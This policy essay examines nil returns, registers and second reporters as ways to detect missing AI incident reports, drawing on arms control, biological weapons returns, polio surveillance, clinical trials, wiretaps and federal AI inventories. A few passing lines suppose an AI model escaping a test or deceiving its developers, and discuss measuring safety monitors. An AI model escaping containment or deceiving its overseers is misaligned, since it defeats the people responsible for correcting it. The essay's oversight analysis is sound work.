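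OpenAI didn't need a canary to disclose this request. If it had been publishing one that read "we have never received a request to restrict a model", it would have had to remove the statement in June and couldn't have used it to signal the next request. Apple's canary had the same weakness, because a company that has received one request can't truthfully say "never" again. A statement that covers only a particular month or model can return after a request and disappear again to signal another. But if requests come every month, a monthly canary stays missing and readers stop learning anything new from it.

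Requests seem to have become common. A presidential order introduced reviews in June, which Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described as "nominally voluntary". In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares its hidden reviews to "a secret regulatory regime".

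The rules behind these decisions are secret too. On 4 August, officials went through a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but the White House wouldn't release it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

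An expected model may fail to appear because it is unfinished, because the company found a danger in its own tests, or because officials objected. A canary for each model could help outsiders identify when officials had objected, but not why. The officials might have worried about the model's hacking skills or the company's security, or they might have had a political reason unrelated to safety.

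If published criteria let officials hold back a model only for its ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, for example, a missing canary would point to one of those dangers. ARI proposes that the law set the criteria for emergency orders to halt a model, and that each order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Officials would have to justify a longer delay to a judge, even if the public never learned of it.

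## Systems that require a statement that nothing happened

Nil returns, which are reports that nothing happened, differ from warrant canaries because they go to an authority that can see who hasn't sent one. Arms control and public health systems have used them for decades. Governments face no real penalty for skipping the two arms control returns described here, so the record of those two shows how well nil returns work without enforcement.

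### Arms imports and exports

The UN Register of Conventional Arms dates from December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. By 31 May each year, governments report their imports and exports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. A government that traded none files a nil return. *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the UN disarmament office's request for this year's reports, also mentions "rolling nil returns", in which one declaration covers several years. These save effort, but a government that signs one is partly predicting its imports, because the declaration covers future years.

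Governments filed 124 reports on their arms transfers for 2001 but only 41 for 2021 by the end of September 2022, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022). Most of the decline came from nil returns, which state that a country had no transfers to report. These made up 59% of all reports in 2000–2003, or around 70 a year, but only 10% for 2020. Countries with transfers to declare reported more consistently. All 20 of the largest exporters since 1992 have reported at least once, and half have reported for at least 27 of the 30 years.

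Countries that stop filing because they have nothing to declare make it harder to spot a country that is hiding a purchase, just as forgetful companies made it harder to spot concealers in the first section's example.

A UN expert group blamed the decline on staff shortages, overlapping reporting duties and governments' lack of interest in a register that doesn't address terrorism or organised crime. The register's secretariat also had little capacity to follow up on missing reports.

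Participation has since recovered somewhat. Slides from the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat show between 65 and 79 reports for each year from 2021 to 2025. Some of these came late. For 2021, 41 reports had arrived by September 2022 and another 24 came later, so a missing report in September 2022 did not necessarily mean that a country had refused to file. The treaty has also made filing easier. Its members must submit a similar annual report, and since 2021 they have been able to let the secretariat forward it to the UN. They allowed this for 41 of the 70 reports they had filed for 2025.

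The treaty's own reports are legally required, but compliance is incomplete there too. Control Arms (2026), a campaign group that monitors the treaty, found that 68% of members had reported for 2024 by its cut-off date. Members have also become more secretive, withholding two of 54 reports from the public in the first year and 20 of 64 for 2021.

There is little evidence on how many nil returns are false. But every arms shipment has a buyer and a seller, so an exporter's report can expose an importer's false one. Ukraine's report for 2007 listed tanks and artillery as exports to Kenya. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route, and journalists and arms specialists then established that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan.

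### "Nothing to declare" about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Instead, its members exchange yearly returns on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. The returns are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. In 1991 members added a cover sheet with two boxes for each subject, "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

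The boxes were meant to make the returns easier to read. But the European Union's *Enhancement of the Confidence-Building Measure (CBM) Process* (2006), which examined the returns for 2000 to 2005, found that governments used the boxes in different ways.

| Box ticked | If the form is blank | If the form has entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to declare | There is nothing | Unclear, but perhaps the government thinks the entries unimportant |
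| Nothing new to declare | Earlier information still holds | Probably the same information as last year |
| Both | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Neither | Unexplained gap | Ordinary return |

Even when a government ticked "nothing to declare" and left the form blank, the EU found it hard to tell whether the government had nothing to declare or was unwilling to share what it had. The EU proposed a single question with four possible answers: something to declare for the first time, a change to an earlier declaration, no change since a stated year, or nothing to declare, now or in the past. Members didn't agree to revise the forms that year. In August 2025, the head of the convention's support unit told a meeting in Geneva that governments were still answering the cover sheet in different ways, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2025).

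An AI developer's nil return could be ambiguous in the same way. "No incidents to report" might mean that no incidents occurred in the period, or that the developer has nothing to add to an earlier report on an ongoing incident.

More members of the Biological Weapons Convention now file returns, while nil returns to the arms register have fallen sharply. Convention members filed 17 returns in 1987, 53 in 1996 and 33 in 2003. They filed 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). SIPRI counts 190 members. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

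Members face no penalty for a missing return and disagree on whether they have to file. The BWC Implementation Support Unit sends a reminder three months before the deadline and offers help. Its web page *How to submit* assures latecomers that a late return is ["much better than failing to make a submission at all"]. Since 2022 the unit has also held 55 training events for 1,888 people. It gives its outreach much of the credit for the rise, though it was asking for steadier funding at the time and so had a reason to think so. Still, nine countries filed for the first time in 2025, and the unit considers the first return the hardest.

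The convention also shows that an authority can publish that a government has filed while keeping the contents secret. Governments made 65% of their 2025 returns available only to other members, but the support unit's website shows who has filed and when. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a CBW Events newsletter for outside observers, could therefore report that the latest return had come from Nigeria on 11 August.

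For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information in the returns, and several thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for checking a return or asking about it afterwards.

A complete filing record doesn't prove that a country is honest. Russia told the Geneva meeting that it had taken part every year since 1987. In 1987 the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The forms didn't ask about weapons programmes until members added that question in 1991.

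Filing the returns has also become routine, and several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they start from the previous year's return and update it. When the support unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for the returns, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' returns, and only 7% said they did so regularly.

### Clinics that report zero cases

Health authorities use zero reporting to look for polio. Every week or month, each designated clinic or hospital reports how many children it saw with sudden, limp paralysis, the main sign of the disease. If it saw none, it reports a zero. The World Health Organization's usual target is for at least 80% of the expected reports to arrive on time, and health authorities track this rate by district. A missing report is a reason to phone or visit the clinic. Surveillance officers also visit the most important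 hospitals regularly and search the patient registers for cases that staff didn't report.

The WHO can check whether reports of zero cases are reliable because children also develop this kind of paralysis for reasons other than polio. A working system should find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. In a region with five million children, doctors should therefore find at least 50 cases a year even if polio has gone. If they find only ten, they are probably missing at least four cases in five, and would miss most polio cases too.

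Reports that nothing happened can still mislead. The WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, more than a year after the last known case. In August 2016 Nigeria confirmed new cases in Borno state. The virus was most closely related to a strain last seen there in 2011, and had apparently circulated undetected for about five years while the Boko Haram insurgency kept health workers out of much of the state. Good reporting from the accessible districts could not show whether the virus was circulating in the others, so an authority needs to know where each zero report comes from as well as how many it has received.

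### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed something similar for AI. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), covered activities rather than incidents. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations
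- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

Notifications would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model did in red-team tests, where testers try to make it misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

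After notifying the bureau, a company with nothing further to report would have had to affirm each quarter that it had "no applicable activities", until it had done so seven times in a row. A company that notified the bureau in April 2025 and then had nothing further to report would have sent affirmations from July 2025 to January 2027. After that, it could lawfully have stayed silent until it planned new applicable activities.

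This left a large gap, because a company that had never notified the bureau did not have to file affirmations. If a new developer had secretly trained a huge model, the bureau would have received nothing from it, just as it received nothing from companies that did not train models.

The bureau's introduction to the rule seems to go further. It says that "covered U.S. persons" with nothing to report must affirm this each quarter, and it defines the term as all US citizens, residents and companies. Taken literally, this would have required everyone in the country to email the government each quarter to confirm that they were not training a very large AI model. The binding text avoided this by exempting all newcomers. A better solution would have been to list the companies with enough computing power to come near the thresholds and require a return from each.

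The introduction also described the seven affirmations as statements that nothing had *changed* since the last report, which again confuses "nothing" with "nothing new". A company halfway through a long training run might have had no changes to report, but it did have an applicable activity.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large. Only the government would have seen their filings. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The rule had no provision for publishing who had filed, so only officials could have learned something from a missing affirmation.

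Someone with a training run to hide would have risked a heavier penalty by signing a false affirmation than by sending nothing. Under the Act, a wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A separate federal law punishes false statements to the government with up to five years in prison.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not finalised. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The department had sent AI companies a one-off compulsory survey in January 2024, but the quarterly affirmations never began, so nobody knows whether companies would have filed them carefully.

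### Boilerplate, burden and ignorance

One objection is that companies will soon sign nil returns without thinking. The biological returns suggest that they will, at least when nobody reads the returns. The threat of punishment may still deter a company that knows of an incident from signing a false one. The greater danger is that an honest signer stops checking. A form that changes little from year to year makes this more likely, so the regulator could ask for something the signer has to look up, such as the number of alerts staff investigated in the period. It could then compare a few of the answers with the company's records.

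The thresholds in the Commerce Department's rule exempted small firms, which might otherwise have found the returns a burden. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Most of that time would presumably have gone on answering the bureau's detailed questions, since the affirmation itself was an email.

The arms register gives more reason for concern. Nil returns take little work, but dozens of governments stopped sending them because they gained nothing by filing and faced no consequences for skipping it. An AI regulator that extended the duty to file nil returns to smaller firms could expect firms to stop filing too, unless it sent reminders and followed up. It could also let one return satisfy several authorities, as the Arms Trade Treaty does.

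A nil return can also be true only because nobody looked. The Commerce proposal largely avoided this problem, because a company can hardly train a model of that size without knowing it. Developers can more easily miss incidents, and may even prefer not to find them, as the section on legal duties explained. As in polio surveillance, developers could state in each return how many minor incidents and false alarms they found, since a developer with millions of users should find some every month. If a developer reports far fewer than others with similar products, its "no serious incidents" deserves less trust. A developer could also plant harmful test conversations among the real ones and report what share its monitors caught.

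Companies should have to keep their logs until the reporting period ends, and long enough afterwards for an inspection. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this may be too short when an attacker compromises an AI agent gradually. It is also too short for a yearly nil return, because a company could delete January's logs in July and truthfully sign a statement in December that its records showed no incident.

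### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company could argue that a required statement violates the First Amendment. Warrant canaries rely on the idea that the government can't force a company to lie. An honest nil return is true, however, and the government has more freedom to require true statements. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, it can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

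*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a reporting law can go beyond that. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to submit reports to the state's attorney general twice a year, for publication. The companies had to say whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories, and how they dealt with such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The judges thought the requirements made companies express opinions on controversial subjects, so they applied strict scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard and found that the law demanded more than it needed to. They suggested that a narrower law could have required companies to say whether they moderated a category without making them define it publicly. In February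 2025 California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

An earlier case concerned a required statement much closer to a nil return. A federal rule made some manufacturers declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". "DRC conflict free" meant free of minerals that finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement in 2014 because it made companies describe their own products as morally tainted. The court confirmed its decision the next year. Manufacturers still had to investigate their supply chains and report on them.

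The wording of an AI nil return therefore matters. "None of the events listed in the law occurred between January and March" is a statement of fact about the company's own business, so it should have a good chance under *Zauderer*. "Our models pose no unacceptable risk" is an opinion on a disputed subject, and looks much more like what the Ninth Circuit rejected. The list of events could also cause trouble if deciding whether one occurred requires a contested judgement, such as whether a model meant to deceive its developers.

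It would also help if companies sent their statements only to the regulator, as under the Commerce proposal, and the regulator published a list of the companies that had filed. Companies would then not have to tell the public anything.

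## Registers and second reporters that expose a missing report

An authority can notice a missing nil return only if it knows who owed one, so the Commerce Department's rule would have missed new developers. In the United States, lists show which reports to expect for clinical trials and wiretaps, and outsiders use them to count the missing reports.

### Clinical trials without results

Companies and universities have long left many trial results unpublished, and someone who reads only the published ones can't tell how many are missing. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of the trials it covers to enter them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, and to submit a summary of the results within a year after the final measurement of the main outcome.

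At first the law was unclear about which trials it covered. Studies from 2012 and 2015 found very low compliance, but they counted some trials that didn't have to report results. The government clarified the rules in 2016, and the first results under the new rules were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and sorted it.

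| Group of trials | Number |
|---|---|
| On the register | 316,342 |
| Outside the reporting rules | 294,817 |
| Under the rules but not yet due | 16,650 |
| Past the usual deadline, with permission to delay | 666 |
| Due | 4,209 |
| Due, and reported on time | 1,722 (40.9%) |
| Due, and reported late | 964 (22.9%) |
| Due, with no results | 1,523 (36.2%) |

The sorting rules out the innocent reasons for a missing result. Overdue trials made up less than 0.5% of the register, so someone who picked a trial at random and found no results would have learned almost nothing. Among the 4,209 trials that were due, a missing result meant that the sponsor had broken the law. If the permissions to delay had been secret, outsiders might have counted another 666 trials as overdue, and up to 30% of their accusations would have been wrong.

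A simple count of missing reports can badly mislead. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, all more than a year old. It identified only four that owed results under US law, though the true number was probably higher because, according to the study, a court ruling earlier that year had extended the duty to older trials.

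Outsiders have to work out which trials must report results. The register's managers know but don't publish this, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, written by the Oxford group behind the 2020 study. The group infers it from other entries and leaves out doubtful cases. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, explain that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, also uses confidential information, so it may disagree with outsiders about some trials. An AI register could avoid such disagreements by stating next to each entry whether and when a report is due.

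The 2020 study also relied on the dates that sponsors had entered. The law holds sponsors to their own entries, even wrong ones, so a sponsor that forgets to correct a completion date can be in violation because of it. This gives sponsors a reason to keep the record accurate.

A register can reveal a missing result only if someone entered the trial. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Anyone who registers a trial after seeing the data can choose to register only the successes.

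### Overdue results and few penalties

A missing result shows that a sponsor broke the rules, but not why. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results when the agency wrote to sponsors about missing ones in 2026. Some may have done so, but the pattern of missing results suggests that carelessness matters too. In the 2020 study, trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time, even though government agencies have no share price to protect. Small sponsors were much less likely to report than large ones. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff complained mainly of confusion about the requirements.

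One of the study's findings does fit concealment. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to report on time, but those that missed the deadline were more likely to stay silent. Some of those companies may have gone out of business.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. In 2018 the agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance.

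The researchers tried publicity instead. Their website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, names each overdue trial and its sponsor, and calculates the fine the FDA could have imposed. It was still receiving new data in November 2026. But the share of results that arrived on time stopped rising in July 2018, a few months after the first deadlines, and stayed flat for the next 14 months, so publicity alone doesn't seem to have done much in that time.

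The FDA found in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to reporting requirements had no reported results. The Oxford group's earlier figure was 36.2%, but the two methods differ, so the fall may not be real. On 30 March the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

Formal action is much rarer. By that spring, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fines against the eight recipients. Two more companies received letters in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). Califf and colleagues, writing from inside the agency, call the notices "very effective" for the trials that receive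 them. If so, the FDA seldom uses a remedy that works and takes little effort.

Campaigners petitioned the agency to publish its preliminary notices and to start fining offenders. The agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to start issuing fines, citing its discretion, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes. Outsiders can now see more of the breaches, but sponsors face no greater penalty for them than before.

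### Two reports on every wiretap

American police usually need a judge's order to tap a phone. The judge who rules on the request and the prosecutor who makes it must each report it to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the figures and sends them to Congress. Under the timetable in the office's *FAQs*, judges report by 31 January on orders that expired in the previous year, giving the prosecutor's name, the suspected crime and the length of the wiretap. Prosecutors report by 31 March on the cost, the number of people overheard, and any arrests and convictions. So by the prosecutors' deadline, the office should already have a list of the reports to expect and who owes each one.

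Many of those reports don't come in time for publication.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps that judges reported authorising | 2,297 | 1,735 |
| Federal wiretaps with no prosecutor's report | 402 of 1,290 (31%) | 249 of 873 (29%) |
| State wiretaps with no prosecutor's report | 156 of 1,007 (15%) | 80 of 862 (9%) |
| All wiretaps with no prosecutor's report | 558 (24%) | 329 (19%) |

These figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*. The problem isn't new, since the *Wiretap Report 2021* counted 482 missing reports.

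The office prints "NP", for "no prosecutor's report", in its tables where the information is missing, and adds the information to a later edition if it arrives. Neither report mentions a penalty. The office explains that some prosecutors may have waited to protect an investigation, while others filed late or sent incomplete forms. Readers can't tell which reason applies to a given "NP". Separate labels for a permitted delay, an incomplete form and an overdue report would show the reason, with little risk to the investigation because the judge's report has already made it public.

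Double reporting also removes much of the incentive to withhold a report. A prosecutor who never files can hide how much a wiretap cost or how few arrests it led to, but can't hide that it took place.

This works only if the judge or the prosecutor files a report. Neither has to file one to say there were no wiretaps. In 2025, 48 jurisdictions had laws that allowed wiretaps, and 25 of them reported using one. The other 23 may have had no wiretaps, or nobody there may have sent in the forms. The office also leaves out reports that fail its data checks, so a badly completed form can keep a wiretap out of the count.

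### Receipts for confidential reports

An authority that keeps a report secret can still publish a receipt for it. ClinicalTrials.gov has done this for results its staff are checking. Until they post the results, the trial's page carries the label "Results Submitted", so readers know the sponsor has filed them.

The register labels a trial "No Results Posted" if it has received no results. Its guide, *About the Results Database*, lists four possible reasons: the law may not cover the trial, the trial may still be running, the deadline may not have passed, or the sponsor may have applied for a delay. The guide doesn't mention that the sponsor may have missed its deadline.

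Sponsors can also cancel a submission before the checks are finished. The Bennett Institute puts those trials in a separate category, "Overdue (cancelled results)". An AI authority should likewise record withdrawals next to the original receipt. Otherwise, a developer could file an empty form on the last day, get a receipt and withdraw the form a week later.

The simplest receipt is a filing number. The authority numbers reports in the order they arrive and publishes each number with the date and the developer's name. If the published numbers skip from 41 to 43, readers know an entry is missing. To avoid alerting rivals as Ding describes, the authority should number every periodic return, including those with nothing to report.

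A filing number doesn't identify what the developer filed. If the report becomes public three years later, readers must trust the authority's assurance that nobody has rewritten it. A cryptographic hash solves this problem. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the common SHA-256 function). Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find another document that produces the same string.

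A receipt with a hash would work like this:

1. The developer adds a long random number to its report and computes the hash.
2. It sends the report, the random number and the hash to the authority in confidence.
3. The authority recomputes the hash to check it, then publishes it with the date and keeps the report secret.
4. If a court or legislature later releases the report and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

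The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be completed in only 1,048,576 ways, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched. With a long random number in the document, there are far too many possibilities to try.

The authority must also accept only one current report from each developer for each period. Otherwise a developer could file hashes of several different accounts and later reveal the one that suited it best. A cautious authority could publish hashes from two unrelated functions, because the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are still unspecified.

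| Question | Filing number | Hash checked by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer file something by this date? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a report released later the same one it filed? | Doesn't show | Yes |
| Does the report include every incident? | Doesn't show | Doesn't show |
| Is the report true? | Doesn't show | Doesn't show |

A developer could file a hash of a false report or a blank page. But unlike a plain filing number, a hash prevents the developer from changing the report later without readers noticing, which makes a lie easier to prove once other evidence appears.

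*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a more ambitious system for sealed surveillance orders. One judge had already proposed a public cover sheet with basic facts about each sealed case. In this system, judges, investigators and technology companies also publish commitments, which fix a secret record much as a hash does. They can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their records are consistent with each other without revealing the contents. Another technique adds up figures from many courts while each court keeps its own figure secret.

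The researchers found that the system ran efficiently at the scale of the federal courts. It was still a proof of concept, and MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that they were looking into a prototype with individual judges. An AI authority could use the adding-up technique to publish the industry's total number of incidents without revealing any company's share, though the total would still depend on what each company chose to enter.

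### What AI developers could register

Trial registers work well because a trial is planned and has an end date, so everyone knows when the results are due. Nobody plans an incident, so an authority can't list incidents in advance, but it can list the companies or activities that might cause one and require a report on each. Some governments already list AI systems they use, and some bills would create a register of developers.

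| What goes on the register | Reports outsiders could then count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | One return per company per period | Companies the authority doesn't know about |
| Large training runs | A safety report after each run | Smaller runs, and incidents after training |
| Planned evaluations | The result of each test | Tests that nobody registers |
| Model releases | One return per model on the market | Models used only inside the company |

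A list of developers is the easiest register to keep because there are few developers. But it doesn't show which models or tests each report covers.

A register of training runs could reveal a model that a company never announces, but rivals would also learn from it when a competitor had started a large run. The authority could keep the entries secret at first and publish them after a year. A hash published on the day of filing would show that nobody had added or altered entries later.

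Planned evaluations are the closest match to clinical trials. If a developer has to register a safety test and a due date for the result before starting, it can't hide a bad result by letting outsiders assume it never ran the test. But the developer could run the test privately first and register it only if the model passed, as some researchers may do when they register trials late. An outside evaluator could make this harder by registering the test in the developer's place, and inspectors could compare the register with the developer's logs.

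The FDA lets companies sell some drugs and devices before they have finished studying them, on condition that they complete the studies later. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, used official records to show that many of these studies were late. An AI developer that releases a model and promises further safety tests could similarly register each promise with a due date, so that a journalist could check whether the tests were late.

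Releases are already public, so a register of them would be hard to evade and would reveal little to rivals. But it would miss the unreleased models that leading companies use internally, which is a serious weakness. I would start with a register of developers, and add planned evaluations once the authority had enough staff to check them against logs.

### Who else could report

A second reporter is most useful when it sees the event independently and loses little by reporting it, as a judge does with a wiretap. No candidate for second reporter in AI is quite as well placed.

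**Cloud providers** can see how much computing power a customer uses, so they could confirm training runs fairly reliably. They see much less of what a model does, though they sometimes notice an attack coming from a customer's account. The second report may also not be independent, because some developers own their data centres or have their cloud provider as an investor.

Outside evaluators know which tests they ran and what they found, but developers often pay them and may control by contract what they publish. A law could override the contract only to require evaluators to tell the authority the name of the model and the date of each test. The authority would then know which results to expect, even if the findings stayed secret.

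**Victims** have the least reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face could have reported the hack in the summer of 2026 whether or not OpenAI did. But a victim may not know that an AI system was responsible, or whose it was, and a company that depends on public trust may not want to admit a break-in.

**Employees** can reveal incidents that a developer noticed and decided not to report. But their silence is poor evidence that nothing was concealed, because they risk their jobs by reporting and no law could sensibly require each of them to file a return every quarter.

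The authority also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. Both reports of a wiretap refer to the same court order, but two reports of an AI incident may have no such reference in common. A developer might report that a model escaped from a test on 9 July, while a victim reports an intrusion by an unknown attacker on 11 July. Both forms should have fields for times, network addresses and the organisations affected, and the authority should give whoever reports first an incident number to pass on to the others.

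Once the authority has matched the reports, it can estimate how many incidents both sources missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, victims report 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Developers therefore reported 60% of the incidents that victims knew about. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, the total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

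The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because developers are more likely to report an incident when they know the victim has noticed it.

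## What governments publish about their own AI

Many governments must also publish lists of the AI systems they use, for tasks such as screening benefit claims or matching travellers' faces. The lists cover systems rather than incidents, but a missing entry is ambiguous in the same way as a missing incident report. The agency may be exempt, late or careless, or it may be hiding something.

### Checking the agencies from outside

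In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) tested how far the US government had obeyed its own AI rules. The Stanford researchers identified 45 instructions in two presidential orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Some set a deadline for a particular document, while others only told agencies to consider something. In October and November 2022, the researchers looked for public evidence that the government had carried out each instruction, and gave it the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

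About 27% of the instructions could be verified as carried out. The government had missed the deadline for seven, and the status of the other 26 was unclear. Those 26 can't all be counted as failures, because officials may have acted without publishing anything.

The 2020 order also required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The researchers started from an official list of agencies and removed those the order exempted (defence, intelligence and independent regulators), which left 220. For each, they checked the web address where the inventory was supposed to be, ran a general web search, and searched the agency's own site and a federal AI library. They found no inventory for 168 of the 220.

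The order didn't specify whether an agency with no AI had to say so. Agencies could also leave out sensitive uses, research, and AI built into common commercial products. An agency without an inventory could therefore have been compliant.

To narrow this down, the researchers used an earlier survey that had found machine learning at 49 of the agencies. Of those, 23 had no inventory that listed any. One of the 23, the housing department, had stated publicly that it had no relevant AI. For the other 22, having no AI was an unlikely explanation, though some of their uses may have been exempt.

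These figures allow a rough guess about all 168 silent agencies. Outside the 49, about 23 agencies had listed at least one use. If 53% of the agencies with AI in that group listed it, the same share as among the 49, then about 20 more had AI and published nothing. Counting the silent agencies among the 49 as well, about 42 of the 168, or one in four, would have had something to report.

The inventories that agencies did publish were also incomplete. Customs and Border Protection runs a face-matching system for travellers and has a public website about it, but its parent department's inventory left the system out. The energy department listed 45 uses from three offices, although another of its offices had reported having more than 60 AI projects.

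The researchers had even more trouble with a second duty, which required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Nobody had said which agencies these were. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer, so they identified 41 likely agencies themselves. Five of these had published a plan, including the energy department, whose plan had the word "None" in every section.

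After the team released its findings in December 2022, at least eight departments and agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Some may have been about to publish anyway, but a list of names seems to have helped.

### The American inventories since then

The US federal AI inventories grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that the number of agencies listing uses rose from 21 to 41 over the same period.

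Much of this growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started to include research projects. Its actual use hadn't changed much, a spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A reader of the 2024 list couldn't have known that hundreds of systems were missing, or why.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventories, has closed one of the gaps that the Stanford team found. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies that use no AI to post a notice on their websites, as they had to in 2024. For agencies that do use AI, a system can still be missing from the inventory for several reasons.

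| Why a system isn't in the public file for 2025 | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| The Defense Department or an intelligence agency uses it | No entry, but the rules name the exemption |
| It is part of a national security system at a civilian agency | No entry |
| It is basic or applied research | No entry |
| The agency told OMB about it but withheld it from the public | No entry |
| The agency retired it and has already listed it once as retired | No entry |
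| The agency forgot it or concealed it | No entry |

FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a tool that can recognise faces, was in the 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one. Under the 2024 rules, agencies had to keep retired systems on the list and mark them, so retirement alone shouldn't explain the missing entry. The Justice Department may have withheld the entry, decided that it no longer met the criteria, or left it out by mistake.

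Agencies give their AI uses ID numbers. These could expose gaps the way filing numbers do, but OMB allows agencies to delete the numbers from the public version. Das and colleagues found 704 entries without an ID number in the 2025 file.

A yearly inventory is also slow to show new systems. In May 2025, US immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records. The news site 404 Media revealed the app, and the Department of Homeland Security listed it in January 2026, according to FedScoop. For most of that time the department wasn't late, because no inventory was due. FedScoop reported in July that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year before the inventory showed it as deployed.

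Outsiders couldn't easily tell when the 2025 inventories were due either. The original publication deadline, 2 December, appeared in internal guidance that FedScoop obtained. The government later moved it to 28 January because of a 43-day shutdown. Anyone who found an agency's page empty over Christmas needed both facts to know that the inventory wasn't overdue.

### Blank answers

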